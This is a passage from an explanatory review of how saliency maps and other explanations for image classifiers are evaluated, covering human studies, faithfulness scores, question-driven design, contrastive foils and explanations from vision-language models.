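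*HIVE* measured persuasion in a separate task, in which participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With every method, they believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The task had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the explanations, since people may believe a computer's label anyway. Nguyen and colleagues included such a group and found that most kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept the network's label. For altered photos of dogs, people accepted more wrong labels as a result.

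Lower trust in a classifier can be the right outcome. In an earlier study that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the image, and participants trusted it less after seeing explanations. The researchers could count this as a success only because they had built the fault into the classifier. For an ordinary classifier, a change in trust does not show whether users have become better at judging it.

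The largest collection of human judgements here is the PASTA dataset, from *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024). It covers 20 explanation methods, 1,000 images and several kinds of classifier. Five of the 24 trained annotators answered six questions about each explanation, which gave 633,000 ratings. The questions include whether the explanation matches how the annotator would explain the predicted class, whether it can be trusted and whether it is easy to understand. On these questions, annotators preferred saliency maps to explanations made of named concepts. They did not have to use the explanations for a task, so the dataset measures what people think of them but not whether they help.

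Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, so that researchers could score new explanations without recruiting anyone. They tested it on images and methods outside its training data. For the question about matching the annotator's own explanation, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating, while a randomly chosen annotator had 0.84. For ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72. The comparison slightly favours the annotator, whose own rating helps determine the most common one, but the program is still far from replacing people.

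They compared the program's ranking of three attribution methods with another study's and called the results consistent. Both rankings put Guided Backpropagation last, but the other study ranked RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM, while the program ranked Grad-CAM slightly ahead of RISE.

The researchers then used the program to steer RISE towards maps that people would like. Moderate steering made the maps locate objects a little more precisely. When the researchers optimised for predicted preference alone, the maps began to highlight areas that did not matter and omit others that did. This is unsurprising, since they had warned that this setting ignores the network's behaviour, but it shows what could happen if a benchmark rewarded preference alone.

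In another application, the program picked the best-liked explanation for each image. These had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues infer that explanations can become more appealing without becoming less faithful, but both values are close to zero, so they give little support to any claim about faithfulness.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) proposes an attribution method that assigns importance to connected shapes instead of pixels. Its user study measured performance and preference in the same 43 people. Participants first saw part of a photo, chosen by one of four methods, and picked the object's name from a short list. The visible area was the same size for every method. Participants then saw the whole photo with its correct label and all four heat maps, and chose the clearest and most accurate.

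| Method | Named the object correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

MorphoSHAP was by far the favourite, although people were slightly more accurate with Grad-CAM, which few preferred. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that their method, MorphoSHAP, significantly improves accuracy, but their statistical test shows only that the four methods differ, not that MorphoSHAP beats Grad-CAM. They also report that MorphoSHAP was the fastest to use, but the differences in time were not significant. No group saw a randomly chosen part of the photo.

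They call the naming task forward simulation, which means predicting what a model will do. But participants named the object, not the network's prediction, so the question they answered was "What is in this picture?" A map can help people answer that without revealing anything about the classifier.

People also seem to value explanations beyond the help they get from them. Participants in *HIVE* said they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. They said this after a task in which explanations had often failed to help them identify the right class. When they learned their results, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method, and several said they had expected to do better.

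### Whether automatic scores predict human results

In two studies, automatic localization scores were poor predictors of how much a map helps people, which is one reason researchers still need human studies. Nguyen and colleagues checked three of these scores, including the Pointing Game, on photos that the network had classified correctly. The correlation between a map's score and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. *HIVE* reports almost no relationship between localization scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

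This is good evidence against using localization as a stand-in for usefulness, but it doesn't show whether well-placed maps help people catch mistakes. When every label is correct, people are accurate whenever they accept the label, so the correlations found by Nguyen and colleagues show only that well-placed maps did little to make people accept correct labels.

Neither study included deletion, but Colin and colleagues compared the deletion scores of their six methods with how useful each method was in the three scenarios. They found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf scenarios. They conclude that current faithfulness scores predict usefulness poorly, and that focusing on them may lead to less useful methods.

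The data don't fully support the warning. Each scenario included only six methods, and none of them helped in the fox scenario, so differences in usefulness there may be due to chance. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could go undetected. The results do show that a method with a better deletion score won't reliably help people more.

No single ranking of the methods could have predicted the results in both scenarios where maps helped. Grad-CAM was best on huskies but in the lower half on leaves, while plain gradients tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves. The rank correlation between the two scenarios is about −0.1. This suggests that the best method depends on what the user is trying to find out, although the photos and networks also differed between the scenarios, and the differences between methods were small on leaves.

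Human studies can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method in one of their scenarios costs about $50, and one of the Grad-CAM studies in *HIVE* cost $70. Kim, Meister and colleagues find the money less of an obstacle than the time and expertise needed to design the study and its interface.

### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

A common objection to human studies is that people cannot see inside the network, so they will favour maps that look sensible. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) raises a related problem in research on text. Researchers often support a method by showing that it highlights the words a person would have chosen, but the network may have relied on other words.

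The objection applies fully to ratings. One PASTA question asks annotators whether an explanation matches their own. If a network relied on the snow behind a husky, a map that faithfully showed this would therefore get a poor rating. The naming task in *MorphoSHAP* has the same weakness, since people can name a dog from its face even if the network used something else.

Colin and colleagues avoid much of the problem by scoring people on whether they predict the network's output, not the true class. A plausible but unfaithful map therefore lowers a participant's score. Suppose a network labels anything on grass a husky, but a misleading map convinces a participant that it relies on faces. For a photo of a wolf on grass, the participant will predict "wolf" and the network will output "husky", so the answer will count as wrong.

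It also matters whether people can see the map when they answer. A visual version of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system would produce sensible highlights only when the label is right, so people could use the map to decide whether to accept the label. These maps would not help in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, because participants had no maps for the new photos.

| Task | What determines the right answer | Map visible for the photo in question? |
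|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's output for a new photo (Alqaraawi and colleagues; Colin and colleagues) | The network's output | No |
| Pick the class the network predicted (*HIVE*) | The network's output | Yes |
| Pick the correct class (*HIVE*) | The true class | Yes |
| Accept or reject a label (Nguyen and colleagues) | Whether the label is true | Yes |
| Name the object from part of a photo (Prabhakaran and colleagues) | The true class | Yes |
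| Rate the explanation (Kazmierczak and colleagues) | No right answer | Yes |

The tasks in the first row protect best against plausible but unfaithful maps, but they do not measure faithfulness. A faithful map may fail to help because it is too complicated to learn from. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of every parameter in a network would be completely faithful but useless.

An unfaithful map can also help people predict a network's output by accident. Suppose a network recognises wolves by snow, but its maps highlight the pine trees that appear in the same photos. People would learn to predict "wolf" whenever they saw pines, and they would usually be right. Testing them on photos of pines without snow would reveal that the maps are wrong. A deletion test would too, because hiding the trees would hardly change the network's score for wolf.

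## Choosing the explanation and the test from the question

Researchers in the usefulness studies started with an attribution method and then chose a task to try it on. A design team can instead find out what users want to know and then look for an explanation that answers it.

### From questions to techniques

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, divide this work into four steps:

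1. Designers ask users what they would want an AI system to answer, why they would ask it, and what a good answer would look like.
2. The team sorts the questions into categories, decides which ones matter most, and separately lists the users' reasons for asking.
3. Designers and engineers look up each category in a table of explanation techniques and choose candidates.
4. The team builds a prototype, checks it against the users' reasons and revises it.

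The categories come from the XAI Question Bank by Liao and colleagues. The table below follows three questions about a photo through the guide.

| Question | Category | Suggested explanation | Example techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car rather than a convertible? | Why not | Features that secure the current label, changes that would produce the other label, or typical examples of the other class | Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), ProtoDash |
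| What would change the answer? | How to be that | Features that would alter the label if they changed, or very similar examples with a different label | CEM, DiCE |
| How reliable is this? | Performance | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, known strengths and limits | Uncertainty Quantification 360, model cards |

CEM searches for features whose presence or absence decides the prediction. ProtoDash selects typical examples, and DiCE generates slightly altered inputs that change the prediction. Model cards are standard documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works.

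CEM appears in both of the first two rows because their questions, "Why not?" and "How to be that?", are similar. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) distinguishes them by what the user wants. A user who asks "Why not?" has seen an unexpected prediction and wants to compare it with the expected one. A user who asks "How to be that?" wants a different result and needs the smallest or most practical change that would produce it.

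The guide lists attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP under plain "Why" questions but not under any of these three. That doesn't rule out contrastive saliency maps, since the guide mostly covers techniques in popular software toolkits, and Liao, Pribić and colleagues call it only a suggestion. A contrastive map at least partly answers the first question.

The second question cannot be answered from a saliency map. The map may show that the roofline matters, but not whether the label would change if the roof were folded, painted black or photographed from behind. To find out, someone has to make the change and run the classifier again.

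A map can't answer the third question either. It can cover the dog's face equally well whether the classifier gets the photo right or wrong. Reliability depends on how often the classifier is right in similar cases, and a map of one photo has no information about other cases. According to Liao and Varshney, recent studies repeatedly found that showing the uncertainty of each prediction did more than explaining it to help people rely on an AI system when they should.

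### A hospital example

Liao, Pribić and colleagues tried the process with a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why the system gave a prediction, six asked what they could do to lower the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. The team did not include "why not" questions among its four priorities.

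The team chose a ranking of the patient's risk factors to answer "Why" and CEM to answer "How to be that", but the first CEM prototype listed past emergency visits among the factors to change. The engineers then excluded features that nobody can change, and the designers linked others to practical help, such as programmes for quitting smoking. A birdwatcher who wants to take a better photo could have the same problem, because it doesn't help to know that the bird would need a white eyebrow to get a different label.

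The answer to the performance questions was less satisfactory. The participants wanted to know where the system was weak, such as which groups of patients it worked less well for. The engineers doubted that a general description of its limits would be reliable, so the team displayed a confidence level with each prediction. The confidence level can warn a doctor about one patient, but it does not identify the groups the doctor asked about.

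The participants' reasons for asking "Why?" also varied. Some wanted to understand the patient, while others wanted to choose a treatment, decide whether to spend more time on the case, or judge whether to believe the prediction. A team that looked only at the wording would give all of them the same explanation and might test it on the wrong task. Recording the users' reasons separately, as the process requires, helps avoid this.

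The process has had little testing. Liao, Pribić and colleagues describe two projects, one of them unfinished, and do not compare the results with those of another design process. They also left out the final hospital system and the last round of user research for commercial reasons.

Some outside evidence suggests that the type of explanation should suit its purpose. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment by Dodge and colleagues with a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Explanations of how a defendant would have to differ to be rated low-risk were better at revealing unequal treatment of similar people than two general descriptions of the program. The program used personal records, though, so the result may not carry over to heat maps.

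### Choosing the foil

A contrastive explanation also needs a foil, and the runner-up class may not be the one the user has in mind.

Suppose an app labels a marsh wren as a house wren, with probabilities of 0.60 for house wren, 0.25 for winter wren and 0.10 for marsh wren. The user noticed a white eyebrow and expected marsh wren, but the app uses the runner-up, winter wren, as the foil. Its map therefore highlights the tail, which is much shorter in winter wrens. The user may conclude that the app ignored the eyebrow, although the map didn't compare house wren with marsh wren.

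Weighted contrast, which compares a class with all its rivals at once, has nearly the same problem here. It gives winter wren a weight of 0.63 and marsh wren only 0.25. Choosing the foil from the same group of classes doesn't help either, because all three birds are wrens.

Letting the user name the foil avoids the error, but only if the user knows the name and the classifier has a class for it. A beginner may think the label looks wrong without knowing the right one. The app could offer its top five labels. In this example the list would include marsh wren, but when the classifier is confidently wrong, the right label might be much further down. A list can also suggest alternatives the user had not considered.

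The program could instead infer the foil from context, as people do in conversation. An app has clues such as where the user took the photo, the label of the previous photo or a correction the user has just entered. If the photo came from a salt marsh, marsh wren would be a sensible guess. But the guess could be wrong, and the user couldn't tell from the heat map alone. A caption such as "house wren rather than winter wren" would at least make the mistake visible.

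Wang and Wang, Xie and colleagues, and Elisha and colleagues used rules to choose the foil in their experiments, so their results cannot show how often the runner-up is the class a user would have named. Researchers could measure this by asking people which label they expect before showing them the classifier's output.

### Fitting the test to the use

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that evaluation should also start from how an explanation will be used. They collected 12 criteria for a good explanation from earlier papers. They then asked 35 researchers and data scientists who work on explainable AI, and 32 crowd workers with investing experience, to rate the importance of each criterion in different situations from 1 to 5. The table shows the combined average ratings for four criteria.

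| Situation | Faithfulness | Conveys uncertainty | Easy to understand | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a decision with AI advice | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Assessing what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 3.94 | 4.19 | 4.03 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 4.06 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

Faithfulness has a high rating throughout, so I see no reason in the survey to drop faithfulness tests. The other columns vary more. An auditor needs a complete explanation even if it is hard to follow, while someone deciding whether to take the AI's advice doesn't need a complete one but does need to know how uncertain the advice is.

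Liao, Zhang and colleagues point out that tasks in which people predict a model's output, like the one Colin and colleagues used, do not measure how well an explanation conveys uncertainty. They suggest testing whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain. The accept-or-reject task that Nguyen and colleagues used also suits the question "How reliable is this?" better than a prediction task does.

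For "What would change the answer?", the obvious test is to make the suggested change and check whether the classifier gives the desired label. For "Why A rather than B?", a removal test should record both classes' scores.

The survey measured opinions, not how well people performed with different explanations. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications such as hiring and medical diagnosis, but with about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference. The criteria also don't include whether the explanation answers the user's question, which this subject needs. The closest criterion is interactivity, meaning that the user can ask follow-up questions. Someone who wanted to know why a car was not a convertible could be told why it is a sports car, and still give that explanation top marks for faithfulness, completeness and clarity.

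### Documentation for saliency methods

A developer who knows what users are asking still has to find out which attribution methods suit the question. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) propose a standard document for each method. They reviewed 25 papers that introduce methods and 33 evaluations, and identified ten attributes for a card to cover. Five describe how the method works, such as whether it gives the same attribution map every time and how much it depends on its settings. Three describe how the map responds to changes in the photo, the label or the model, and two describe how people read the map.

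A method's settings can greatly affect the explanation it produces. Integrated Gradients compares a photo with a blank starting image, usually black. In an X-ray, black pixels can mark a fracture, and a black starting image would make the method treat those pixels as unimportant. With a card, a hospital's software supplier would know to choose a different starting image.

Label sensitivity is the attribute most relevant to contrastive and group-level questions. It measures how the map changes when the user asks about a different class. Existing tests include shuffling the labels and switching from narrow labels to broad ones. If a method draws the same map for sports car and convertible, subtracting one map from the other leaves nothing. A method that passes these tests can still be wrong about the difference, because its maps could change in ways that don't match the classifier's behavior.

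Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used saliency methods and had chosen them mainly for their popularity. Five of the eight considered label sensitivity essential, but other priorities conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlight as little as possible, because colleagues had to interpret hundreds of features, while a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every feature that might reveal a fault. These differences are direct evidence against a single ranking of methods for all users, though the group was small and the researchers already knew four of its members.

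The ten attributes don't include the target function, so a developer could read a card and still not know whether a particular map explains a logit, a probability or the difference between two classes. Each map would need a caption that states the target function.

### Putting explanations into words

A system that accepts typed questions could let users name the foil and ask follow-up questions. The video system of Akula and colleagues takes a similar approach. For people making decisions with AI advice, the experts surveyed by Liao, Zhang and colleagues rated interactivity highest of all the criteria, at 4.29.

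Some newer tools use a language model to explain another program's output but do not let the user choose the question. One is *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), where the question is always "Why class A?" It takes a photo and one class and finds the parts of an image classifier that contributed most to that class. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, then names the visual pattern each part responds to and writes a summary.

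For a photo of a lizard labelled American chameleon, the summary attributes 40.62% of the influence to "lizards" and 21.29% to green leaves or stems. The figures for all five patterns add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares of the top five patterns' combined influence, although a reader could easily mistake them for shares of the whole decision.

The language model's wording can also make a strange result sound sensible. In a photo labelled cheeseburger, a part of the classifier that responds to wooden sticks was active on the chips. The language model's explanation was that chips resemble sticks and often accompany cheeseburgers. This may be correct, but the tool did not test it by changing the photo. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the quality and helpfulness of eight explanations. These ratings measure what people think of the text, not whether it is faithful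 to the classifier.

### When the model explains itself

Vision-language models take an image and a typed question and generate a text answer. They can also generate reasons for that answer, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced it.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, May 2026) tested four such models on photos of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each model saw one or five labelled examples of two to four classes, then classified a new photo. In one condition it gave only the label. In the others it also gave an explanation, which ranged from a short text to statements in formal logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal logic. Most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average for the other three fell by less than one percentage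 point.

Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including readability and whether the claims were true of the photo. One quality, local discriminativeness, is close to a contrastive score because it measures whether the explanation mentions features that separate the predicted class from the other options. The average score for this quality was 3.86 with two options and 3.40 with four, so it depended on the alternatives.

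In the short-text condition, the models had to explain why the evidence supported the chosen class over the alternatives, while in the next condition they only had to list features. Discriminativeness scores were almost the same, at 3.69 and 3.62. The score rose to 3.91 when the models had to write if-then rules from the labelled examples and pick the one that fitted best. Writing the rules may have led the models to compare the classes, but the conditions also differed in other ways.

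Discriminativeness was also the quality most consistently linked to correct answers. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had found the right evidence, but part of the link may exist regardless of what the model relied on. If a model labels a beagle as a foxhound, its explanation is likely to score badly because the photo has few features that would single the dog out as a foxhound.

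The judge's scores agreed fairly well with those of three researchers on a sample of 192 cases. But neither the judge nor the researchers could see what evidence the model had used. A model could recognise a flower by its leaves but get full marks for describing the petals accurately. To catch this, a tester would have to alter the petals and see whether the answer changed.

### Heat maps for typed questions

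Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used altered images in this way to test heat maps. All their questions have the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?", and experts had already drawn boxes around the relevant areas. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if it passed three checks:

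1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

These checks make the box much better evidence of what the model used than an ordinary outline drawn by a person. Across six models, 3,940 cases passed.

The researchers then compared 11 existing attribution methods by how well their maps overlapped the boxes. On one of the three collections of X-rays, gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap, 39%, and Grad-CAM reached 34%. Gradient-weighted attention covered almost the entire box, but about 61% of the area it highlighted was outside. On another collection, where the boxes took up less of the image, none of the 11 methods got above 14%.

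Some of the poor results were due to how the researchers turned heat maps into boxes. When they tuned the cut-off for each method and model, the average overlap for Integrated Gradients doubled from 13% to 26%. That was still below the 38% for their own method, MedFocus. MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time and picks the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It takes its list of regions from one of the three collections, and its lead was largest on that collection.

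The overlap score would also penalize a map that marked only the decisive spot in a box. If removing the finding from a box changes the answer, something in the box matters, but not necessarily all of it. On two of the three collections, simple occlusion, which covers small areas in turn, kept a larger share of its highlighted area inside the boxes than MedFocus did.

The score depends on the question, because a question about an enlarged heart and one about fluid around the lungs have different boxes even for the same X-ray. But every question has to be answered "yes" or "no". A doctor who wanted to know why the model suspected pneumonia rather than fluid in the lungs might need a different region, and the test has no box for that comparison.

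The checks also removed most of the cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the questions passed when the model answered without showing its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues reasonably left out wrong answers, since nobody knew which region had caused them. But a doctor is most likely to ask why when an answer is surprising or wrong, and the results do not show how well any of the methods would explain such an answer.
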